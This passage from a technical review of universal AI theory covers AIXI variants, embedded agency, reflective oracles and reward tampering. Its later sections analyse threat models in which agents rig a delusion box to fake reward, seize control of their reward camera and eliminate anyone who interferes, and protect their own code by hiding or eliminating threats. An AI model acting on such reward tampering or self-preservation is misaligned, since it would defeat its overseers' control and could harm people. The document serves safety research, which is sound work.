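| AIXI | Responses of the environment | Plans over all futures | Highest expected reward under its prior | None beyond its prior |
| Self-AIXI with exploration | The environment and its own actions | Best next action, sometimes random | Within a margin of optimal | Its hypotheses include the true environment and its own policy |
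| AIQI | Its own future reward | Best predicted reward, sometimes random | Within any chosen margin of optimal | Its hypotheses include the true distribution of its rewards |

The assumption about AIQI's hypotheses, called a *grain of truth*, is hard to meet because the agent uses those hypotheses to make predictions, which affect its policy and therefore its rewards. The hypotheses must include one that correctly describes the resulting rewards. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle can satisfy this requirement, but it is uncomputable.

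The theorems support the second premise in a limited sense. Prediction can replace planning in the long run, but there is no bound on how long that takes, and the universal predictors are uncomputable. The guarantees are also asymptotic, so an agent stuck in a trap can still count as optimal.

In a chess experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict the evaluations that the chess engine Stockfish had given to positions from ten million games. Using these predictions to choose moves, with no search, it reached a tournament rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. Memorising positions can't explain the result, because most of the test positions were new. But Stockfish had used search to produce the training labels, so the network learned to imitate the results of planning.

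### Learning to act from records of other people

Language models first learn from what other people did, which causes errors when the models act. In the earlier two-lever example, lever R is better in world B, which has probability 0.2, and lever L is better in world A. If the training records come from experts who knew which world they were in, a network that has learned these records well picks R 20% of the time. After picking R, it assigns probability 1 to world B, because only people in world B pulled R in the records. It is treating its own random choice as evidence about the world. Genewein and colleagues call such errors *causal delusions*.

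AIXI avoids this error because its equation takes actions as given and updates only on the environment's responses. The review describes Pedro Ortega's proposal for making a universal predictor do the same, with a proof that the agent's actions would then differ seriously from the intended ones only a finite number of times. Nobody had tested the proposal when the review appeared in May 2026.

Learning from records of other people's actions causes a different problem for AIQI. Suppose action B leads to a large reward only if a careful step follows, and the people in the records almost never took that step. An agent that learns its reward predictions from these records will conclude that B is worth little, even if it could take the careful step itself. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail this way in environments where AIXI would succeed. AIQI's guarantee covers only an agent that learns from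 its own actions.

Tests in games have shown that language models can fail to act on what they know. In LMAct, a benchmark with up to a million tokens of expert demonstrations, models could explain how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly but often played it badly, and more demonstrations frequently didn't help. In early 2026, Genewein and colleagues judged that performance on interactive tasks was still brittle, but this no longer describes the best systems. By December 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so task length alone is no longer a clear weakness. But this progress doesn't confirm the second premise, because developers also train these agents with reinforcement learning, which lets them learn from the consequences of their own actions.

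Lifelong learning is a gap in the theory. AIXI keeps its entire history, which grows forever. The results on amortized prediction cover a network with fixed weights and sequences of a fixed length, and Li and Teng leave longer sequences as an open problem. They suggest that networks might keep updating their weights after training. But new training can erase old skills, and Kim and Lee point out that this difficulty doesn't arise in universal AI because the theory assumes a perfect Bayesian learner.

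## The agent as part of the world: self-models and other agents

Self-AIXI and AIQI can succeed only if some hypothesis correctly describes their own behaviour. AIXI doesn't need such a hypothesis, because it calculates its actions and predicts only how the environment will respond. It also couldn't have one, because its hypotheses are programs and AIXI is uncomputable. For the same reason, none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI or an equally powerful agent. AIXI-tl has a smaller version of this problem, because it takes far more steps per round than it allows the programs it considers.

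Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player presses buttons and watches the screen, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. They call this kind of agent a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate. A real AI system is an *embedded agent*, because it runs on a computer that is part of the world and someone could damage or upgrade that computer.

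### The anvil

Exact AIXI can't run on a computer, but Bensinger (2014) argues that a good approximation might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. He makes the argument in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI. AIXI's equation assumes that the same calculation will choose all of its future actions, whatever happens to its body. AIXI could learn that an accident stops its robot arm from moving, but not that an accident could change how it makes decisions. If it had learned that grit on its camera lens blurs the picture, it might even expect to see better without the camera.

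Xia suggests that a scanner could report the state of AIXI's own transistors as part of its observations. Bensinger replies that AIXI would predict the scanner's readings correctly and still assume that its decisions don't depend on the transistors. Xia also suggests that engineers could punish AIXI slightly whenever it came near something dangerous. But AIXI would then learn about only the hazards its supervisors had thought of, and it might notice that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button that delivers them. Xia's best idea is to tamper with the hardware in harmless ways, for example by holding a magnet to a fuse so that one arm slows down, until AIXI has learned how its body works. Bensinger doubts that these lessons would carry over to unfamiliar kinds of damage, or to tampering that erases the memory of the lesson.

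Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argued that AIXI-tl couldn't bargain with someone who can read its code. To prove that it would keep its word, it might need to run a particular program internally, but it has no concept of its computations affecting the world except through its actions. In another example from the same debate, a robot earns a reward only if it moves right and then rewrites itself as a program that does nothing. An AIXI-like agent would find a program that does this and copy its outputs, moving right and then staying still. It would get no reward, because its own code would be unchanged.

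Bensinger is right about what AIXI can't represent, but AIXI wouldn't necessarily drop the anvil, because an agent can avoid anvils for the wrong reasons. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop producing output, so it can at least represent an end to its observations. One of Bensinger's readers imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places and shares data between them. After losing one machine, it would find that it could no longer see or act there, and could work out what losing all of them would mean. Bensinger conceded in the comments that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI could start without a conception of death and eventually develop one.

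### Wyeth's off-policy reply

Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. Cole Wyeth disagreed with him until they discovered they were using different definitions of what AIXI does after an action it didn't choose.

Suppose AIXI chooses to move its arm left, but electrodes attached to its hardware make the arm move right. The usual definition records "right" as AIXI's action and has it plan from there. AIXI then behaves as if a friend had pressed the wrong button in a video game and handed back the controller. It treats the wrong movement as the friend's mistake, not as evidence about how the game works, so it learns nothing about the electrodes.

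Wyeth's *off-policy* version ignores the recorded actions and recalculates, from the observations alone, what AIXI would have chosen in each round. It works out that it chose left, but its camera shows the arm moving right, so it can learn that choosing left moves the arm right whenever the electrodes are on.

Let $f$ be the rule by which the tampering changes actions, and let $\mu_f$ be the world $\mu$ with that rule built into it. Wyeth proves that

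$$V_\mu^{\,f\circ\text{off-policy AIXI}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\,\text{AIXI}}.$$

The left-hand side is the expected reward of the off-policy agent when someone tampers with its actions. The right-hand side is the reward ordinary AIXI would expect, with no tampering, in an environment whose rules include the same interference. The agent can therefore treat damage as part of how the environment works. If engineers show it that small physical disturbances override its choices, it should infer that a falling anvil would override them permanently, even if it never believes that a computer makes its decisions.

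This answers a large part of the objection, but it doesn't guarantee the agent survives. AIXI has no better guarantees in $\mu_f$ than in any other world, and a fatal anvil is a trap. The agent is safe only if its earlier lessons have given the dangerous hypothesis enough weight before it first picks up an anvil. Wyeth's argument also applies only to very good approximations of AIXI. A cruder approximation makes better choices as it gets more computing power, and it might mistake its own earlier choices for tampering. Wyeth thinks this could lead some approximations to seek more computing power, but he hasn't been able to prove it.

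He also says that nobody has argued convincingly that the anvil problem would arise for an AIXI approximation. This seems fair, since the case for it is informal and mostly concerns what AIXI can't believe. But nobody has proved that approximations avoid the problem either, and Wyeth accepts that the version with the clumsy friend may eventually destroy itself.

Both sides appeal to human experience. People believed in immaterial souls for thousands of years but still mostly stayed away from cliffs. However, people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly, which suggests that built-in warnings protect us at least as much as understanding does. Engineers could give an AI system similar warnings, but only for dangers they had foreseen. Bensinger made the same objection to punishments.

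Wyeth replies to Soares that people would do no better on the test. A patient who had to produce a particular brain scan before a doctor would treat them would probably fail too. Designers could also add internal computations to the agent's list of possible actions. That seems workable, though proposing it means accepting that AIXI as Hutter defined it would fail the test.

### When two agents model each other

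Other agents are hard to predict even when nothing gets damaged. If two players each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation ever finishes.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, and in an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by doing so. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players who learn about each other in an endlessly repeated game eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium, provided that each gives some prior probability to the strategies the others really use. This is the original *grain of truth* condition.

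*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some round $t$, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first. This policy is of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever.

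The condition fails if they also consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. The best response is now outside the set of policies they consider, so two optimal players would each follow a policy the other had ruled out. Adding that policy to the set may change the best response again. Even the set of all computable policies isn't large enough, because a Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than the environments it considers.

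### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) presents a way to stop this regress. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. The oracle in this paper answers only whether a machine $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The machines can toss coins and query the same oracle, including about themselves.

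The oracle avoids contradiction by answering some queries at random. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Either definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle returns each answer with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. Any answer is allowed when the true probability equals $p$, here one half, so the random answer breaks no rule.

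Write $\lambda_T(1\mid x)$ and $\lambda_T(0\mid x)$ for the probabilities that the machine outputs 1 and 0. The oracle is *reflective* if it always follows two rules:

$$\lambda_T(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{yes},\qquad\lambda_T(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{no}.$$

Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes when $p$ is below 0.3 and no when $p$ is above 0.5, but either answer is allowed in between. In effect, the oracle assigns the missing 0.2 probability to one output or the other, which turns a semimeasure into a proper distribution.

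Leike and colleagues replaced AIXI's hypotheses with all the environments that such machines can produce with the oracle's help. A Bayesian mixture of these environments belongs to the same class. The agent also has to choose actions without going beyond the oracle's power, and ties between actions had been one of the obstacles to computing AIXI. If $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ are the values of two actions on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

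$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\bigr)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. For values of 0.7 and 0.5 the probability is 0.6, so the answer is yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is equally good.

The best policy therefore needs only the oracle. Each agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain other agents of this kind, so every agent has a grain of truth.

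No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit computable. Their algorithm proposes rough answers to the first $k$ questions, runs the machines for $k$ steps to check that the answers are consistent, and then moves on to more questions and finer precision. When it gets stuck, it goes back and revises earlier answers, but each answer eventually stops changing.

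### Which games the theorems cover

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) extends and corrects the 2016 work. Its results depend on what the players know.

| What the players know | Games covered | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| The game and everyone's strategy | Any computable game | An exact Nash equilibrium exists, and players with the oracle can compute it |
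| The game, but not the others' strategies | Endlessly repeated games with computable payoffs, in which everyone sees all actions | Bayesian players eventually play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Neither | Any computable game, repeated or not | With Thompson sampling, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response approaches 1 |

The 2016 paper presented the second result as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing proof and drop the unnecessary condition that the players know the others are Bayesian. In the third case, the players don't need to know that anyone else exists, and their strategies are limit computable.

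A grain of truth isn't enough to ensure that Bayesian players who don't know the game reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, each of two players picks one side of a coin, and the first player wins if they pick the same side. Leike and colleagues give both players dogmatic priors, so each expects zero reward forever if it changes its behaviour. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always picks heads. The second wins only a third of the rounds, but could win them all by playing tails, tails, heads. Neither player experiments, so they never reach an equilibrium.

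Thompson samplers do explore enough, but their guarantee doesn't rule out traps. It holds even if the players' actions have made it impossible for any of them to earn reward again.

Earlier theorems suggested that no large class of strategies could work. One of them, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that always picks actions the random one plays with at least a certain probability. The reflective class doesn't satisfy this assumption, because for some of its random strategies it contains no such deterministic strategy.

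Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different problem. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if both choices have exactly equal value, and adding a small random number to the payoffs breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers fall outside their class, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal. This removes the contradiction but makes the result look delicate, because nothing would keep the ties exact for real players who estimate values with small errors.

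The theorems also require every player to use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can fill in missing probabilities differently. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for real agents. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind.

### Predicting one's own actions

A reflective version of AIXI can share its environment with agents as capable as itself, but it still treats its own actions as coming from outside that environment. The obvious next step is to use Solomonoff's $M$ to predict the whole history, including the agent's own actions. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, *joint AIXI*, and get mixed results.

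In the test environment, each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the joint predictor never reliably converges to this rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of correct rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI takes the actions as given, so the probability it assigns to that series never falls below a fixed positive number. If the joint predictor's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, it learns every deterministic environment. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the sequences that prevent learning.

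*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory on this kind of prediction. The agent's hypotheses are *universes*, each of which describes the agent together with its surroundings, including how the agent learns. The agent is uncertain about its own future actions and learns about them from evidence, as it does about everything else. Its actions can also be evidence about the rest of the universe, especially about other agents that resemble it.

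The difference shows up when an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the agent treats the copy's probability of cooperating as a fixed number $c$, defecting yields an expected $1+4c$ and cooperating yields $3c$, so it defects. Defection is also the rational choice in classical game theory.

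An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the copy will choose. If the copy makes the same choice with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $3q$ for cooperating and $5-4q$ for defecting. Cooperating is better when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%, and for an exact copy $q$ should be close to 1. Philosophers call this *evidential decision theory*. Under its rival, *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its action causes.

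The universal prior gives more weight to universes with such similarities. A universe with two copies of one agent takes fewer bits to describe than a universe with two unrelated agents of the same complexity, because a program can store the agent once and run it twice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior, an agent's policy and its environment always have some mutual information. Similar agents could also arise in practice, for instance when developers build several AI systems from the same base model.

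Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct universal agents that have a grain of truth about whole universes that include the agents themselves. The agents can therefore make consistent predictions about one another, through any number of layers of "I predict that you predict". Meulemans and colleagues also prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to what they call an *ε-subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices.

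In a subjective equilibrium, an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that two copies will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stronger *embedded equilibrium*, which uses the true similarities between agents, but they guarantee convergence only to the subjective kind.

Treating actions as evidence can also mislead an agent. The network that had learned from expert lever-pullers treated its own random choice as evidence that it was in world B, but that correlation between action and world held for the experts, not for the network. The actions of exact copies, however, are correlated. An embedded agent has to learn which correlations apply to it, and the grain of truth condition assumes that one of its hypotheses already gets them right.

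### Limited computation and self-modification

Joint prediction also gives a more direct answer to the anvil problem than Wyeth's repair does. The agent can represent a universe whose laws make a blow to its computer change every later action, which Bensinger said AIXI couldn't do. It still has to give that universe enough weight in time to avoid the blow.

Limited computation is harder to include. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, partly because it is limit computable, but they call its unlimited computing power a serious limitation. An embedded agent has to decide how long to think, and its thinking uses time and energy in the world it is trying to predict, whereas in these theories thinking uses neither.

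The same idealisation makes them poor guides to self-improvement. An agent that already calculates the best action gains nothing from a faster processor, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a limited agent would do if it could upgrade itself. A limited agent may find the effects of damage easier to predict than those of improvement. It can work out roughly what it would do with half its memory, but if it could predict every decision of a much more capable successor, it could already make those decisions itself.

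Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in removing the boundary between agent and world. In their most extreme model, from 2012, the agent is just a group of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and anything that happens on the tape can rewrite those bits. Wyeth and Hutter think the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.

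## Reward as the goal: tampering, mortality and other utilities

AIXI receives its reward as a number that arrives with each observation. In a real system, a physical process must produce that number, and an agent that is part of the world may be able to interfere with that process. This is usually called *wireheading*. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) traces it to a 1954 experiment in which a rat could push a bar that sent current into the reward centre of its brain. A machine's reward usually comes from a program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent might rewrite this program or, if the program learns from human feedback, design an update that makes it always return the maximum.

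### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave AIXI-like agents a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. In every round, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the world's output, and the agent observes only the result.

An agent that maximizes reward will program the box to show a reward of 1 in every round. Suppose it gives probability $P$ to having such a box, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ if it has one and ignores it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per round. Ignoring it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, because a world without a box pays 1 at best. The agent therefore uses the box once

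$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work yields a reward of 0.5, the agent has to be 67% sure that the box exists, and if it yields 0.9, the agent has to be 91% sure. The entry *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with making a similar argument about AIXI before Ring and Orseau did.

Giving the agent a different goal doesn't necessarily help. An agent whose goal is to see certain observations programs the box to show them. One whose goal is to predict its observations correctly makes the box print something trivial, such as endless 0s. Both agents cut themselves off from information about the world, while the reward-seeking agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact.

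Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau studied, only the *knowledge-seeking* agent has no lasting use for the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its world as possible, and it learns nothing from output that it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the best basis for AGI. That goes too far, because the agent has no interest in any task that people set it. Watching a long series of coin tosses would also satisfy it as well as a discovery in physics, because its hypotheses are deterministic programs and each fair toss rules out about half of their remaining weight.

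In a second model, the world can also rewrite the agent's code. Suppose the only possible replacement is a simpleton that does nothing and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The original agent gets the maximum reward from its box for as long as it exists, so it can lose reward only by being replaced. If it knows how this world works, it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent in a similar position might seek safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

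### From reward to tampering in six assumptions

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had already discovered its delusion box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable agent would look for such a shortcut by itself. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains why using an imaginary magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The number is the right measure, but the agent's experience fits two explanations equally well. In the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box, and in the *proximal* model it equals the number that the camera sees.

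The agent can test these models by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera and then eliminates anyone who might remove it.

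The argument needs six assumptions.

1. *The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.* Cohen thinks it must if it has to learn new goals on the job, like a player who faces one unfamiliar video game after another. A system built for one narrow task may not need to.

2. *It plans rationally under uncertainty and will pay for useful information.* Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it.

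3. *The distal model doesn't start out far more probable than the proximal one.* This assumption is easy to dispute. It fails for a chess program, because "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a story about planet Earth and a computer that scores the game. For an agent that has to understand cameras and computers anyway, the proximal model adds little complexity.

4. *Experiments are cheap.* They are not cheap for a *myopic* agent, which cares only about its next few rewards.

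5. *Some course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward.* Cohen means something close to taking over the world, since people would shut down an agent that they caught tampering. An agent whose only output is text in a sealed room may have no such option.

6. *A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker opponent at any game it can win.* Here the game is a contest for resources. The agent can always protect its camera a little better, for instance against comets. Raising the chance of permanent reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999% is still an improvement, and nothing in its goal counts against the energy this takes.

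How much the third assumption matters depends on the agent's horizon. Suppose the proximal model takes 20 more bits to describe than the distal one, which makes it about a million times less probable. Testing the proximal model loses the agent one unit of reward but, if the model is true, adds 0.1 to its reward in every later round. The test is worthwhile only if the agent plans for more than about ten million rounds. Even a strong bias towards the intended explanation may therefore not protect against an agent with a long enough horizon.

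One of the interviewers suggested putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards didn't count. Cohen replied that telling the agent would require a signal, such as a button press, and that a slightly longer proximal model, "the number the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button", would also fit the new data. He allowed that many such complications might make the proximal model implausible, and said he would like someone to study this.

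Researchers also disagree about whether trained systems seek reward at all. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people have this as their goal. Cohen answers that a system that learns new goals as it works must treat some observation as evidence of success, and it could interfere with that observation. He also expects training to correct a system's aims better than evolution corrected ours, because developers can train it on imagined situations, while evolution could not prepare people for sperm banks. Cole Wyeth, in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, still thinks a system might pursue some proxy that matched reward throughout training, though he takes this possibility less seriously than he used to. The 2022 argument doesn't resolve the dispute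 because it assumes an agent that tries to maximize reward.

### The objection that reward is only a signal

A reader who commented on the founding announcement of AIXI Labs thinks the argument starts from the wrong formal problem. AIXI's problem makes reward the goal by definition, but developers use reward to convey what they want. On this view, algorithms designed for AIXI's problem unsurprisingly ignore what the reward was meant to convey. The commenter thinks the right formal problem is an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, and the machine has to infer it from what the person does.

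Cohen and colleagues considered assistance games, but the commenter finds their treatment unconvincing. It pairs an ideally powerful learner with the crudest possible signal from the person, and it ranks hypotheses by a loose analogy to AIXI, which doesn't solve assistance games. People also know that everything they learn about others comes through their own senses, yet they still learn what others want. The commenter adds that developers have settled on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning on separate episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel, and that this combination has lasted because it conveys their wishes reasonably well.

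The best answer is that an assistance game contains the same ambiguity. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a closely related method, the machine gets no reward and infers a person's goal from recordings of what the person did. The person may have been trying to bring about something in the world, but every recorded action also put human-like actions into the machine's memory, so that may have been the goal instead. A machine that adopted the second explanation would take control of its own input. Wyeth makes the related point that assistance games treat the person as a basic part of the problem, while a real machine has only a channel such as a keyboard and screen. He asks what "the utility function of a terminal embedded in the world" would be.

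This answer weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it. Cohen concedes that the unwanted explanation may start out less plausible in inverse reinforcement learning than with reward, and humans are an example of learners that get past the ambiguity. But calling the problem an assistance game doesn't explain how they do it. Someone still has to give the machine a prior that strongly favours explanations about the person over explanations about the channel.

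The commenter's point about current practice is stronger. Confining rewards to short episodes keeps the agent's horizon short and is one of Cohen's own remedies. This protection weakens as developers train systems on longer tasks.

### Utilities other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance* lets AIXI maximize any suitable *utility function* instead of a built-in reward. A utility function assigns a number to every possible history, and it is suitable if the distant future makes little enough difference to that number. Designers could then choose the goal directly. This doesn't remove the delusion box, because a history still contains only the agent's actions and observations.

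A general utility function also raises the question of how to interpret hypotheses that stop producing output, which the usual definition of AIXI answers only implicitly. These hypotheses make the agent's beliefs a semimeasure, meaning that its probabilities can sum to less than one. One interpretation of the missing probability is that the agent dies, in which case the utility function has to assign a number to a history that ends. The other is ignorance, where the world continues but the hypothesis no longer predicts what happens.

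Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the difference with two actions. Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the payment arrives. A reward in round $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$ of its face value. If the missing probability means death, the two simplest policies are worth

$$\text{always 1:}\;\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}=1,\qquad \text{always 2:}\;\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}=\tfrac23.$$

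In the second sum, one factor of $2^{-t}$ is the discount and the other is the chance that the interaction has lasted through round $t$. The safe policy is better.

If the missing probability means ignorance, an ordinary average is no longer defined, because the probabilities don't add up to one. Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*, which for a utility $u$ that is never negative is

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db.$$

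For each level $b$, this counts only the probability of histories that guarantee a utility of at least $b$, whatever happens after the predictions run out. The result equals the lowest expected utility over all ways of assigning the missing probability.

Suppose that every reward has to be either 1 or 2. An agent that always takes action 2 is then sure of a utility of at least 1, since even the worst continuation pays 1 in every round. With probability ½ the predictions last through the first round, which raises the guaranteed utility by ½. With probability ¼ they also last through the second round, which raises it by another ¼, and so on. The total is

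$$1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+\cdots=\tfrac43,$$

so the risky policy now beats the safe one. If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst continuation pays nothing, and the value falls back to 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this is general. As long as rewards are never negative and can be 0, the Choquet integral gives AIXI's usual value, so the two interpretations agree.

The Choquet integral also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function from below, then a program can also approximate the agent's value from below. This can fail under the death interpretation when rewards may be negative. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify the worst-case planning that the Choquet integral involves.

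### Why negative rewards make death attractive

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out what follows if missing probability means death. They proved that an agent that maximizes expected reward treats death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. For such an agent, no outcome is worse than death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and none is better if they lie between −1 and 0.

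We can see this by adding to the example a third action that ends the interaction at once. It is worth 0, so it is the worst choice. If we then lower every reward by 3, action 1 gives a reward of −2 and action 2 gives −1. Always taking action 1 is now worth −2, always taking action 2 is worth −⅓, and ending the interaction is still worth 0, so the agent ends it. In standard reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best. The Choquet integral restores this property because it is a minimum of ordinary expectations, so lowering every reward by 3 lowers every policy's value by 3.

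Martin and colleagues proved this result for an agent that knows its environment. AIXI doesn't, so it has to estimate its chance of dying, and survival biases the estimate downward. Suppose it gives equal weight to a safe world and to one that is identical except for a 10% risk of death in each round. If it survives 20 rounds, the weight of the dangerous world falls to about 11%, even if that world is the real one, because only the agent's death would have been evidence for it. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimated chance of dying tends to zero along the path it follows. It can still be cautious about actions it hasn't tried. If it never steps off a cliff, it gets no evidence about what would happen if it did, so it can go on believing that the fall would kill it.

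"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" tentatively proposes using negative rewards as a safety device. The agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that a suicidal agent is also dangerous, and that designers would have to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself. The proposal also depends on the agent treating missing probability as death, an interpretation that Wyeth and Hutter question.

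### Pessimism and mentors

Cohen prefers to avoid tampering by giving up reward and training systems only to imitate people. For developers who want to go beyond human performance, he has designed agents that avoid anything new unless a trusted mentor tries it first.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent whose caution depends on a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The agent ranks possible worlds by their current weight and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result:

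$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the set of worlds it kept.

In the lever game with a trap, suppose worlds A, B and C have weights of 72%, 18% and 10%. With $\beta=0.95$ the agent considers all three, and it doesn't pull lever R because that would be ruinous in world C. With $\beta=0.85$ it ignores C but still prefers L, because trying R would waste a round in world A. In world B, the agent won't discover that R is better unless someone else pulls it.

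That is the job of the mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. In each round, the agent draws one possible world and one possible model of the mentor from its current beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

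Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event in a chosen complexity class, a high enough $\beta$ makes the probability that the agent is the first to cause it as small as the designers like. The designers don't have to define the event in advance. The theorem breaks the second assumption of the tampering argument, because the agent will probably not hold a piece of paper in front of its camera if the mentor has never done so.

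*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* uses a simpler form of pessimism. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by changing its behaviour but could lose a lot. If $L$ is 1,000 and its routine yields 0.9, a new plan that could yield 1 for ever is worth trying only if the risk of getting $-L$ for ever instead is below about one in 10,000.

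New situations look risky to this agent because of its prior. If a short program can identify the moment when something first happens, the hypothesis that every reward from that moment on is $-L$ is also short, and the agent's past experience cannot have refuted it. Whenever the value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until the value recovers. Mentors also take over at random times so the agent can learn from them.

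The agent's reward-maximizing part never triggers a sufficiently simple, checkable event unless a mentor has already triggered it. The agent also learns to match or beat its best mentor. Over the first $T$ rounds, the number of rounds in which it falls short by more than any fixed margin grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. The 2020 agent had one mentor and no such guaranteed rate, and its safety bound also depended on the complexity of the environment.

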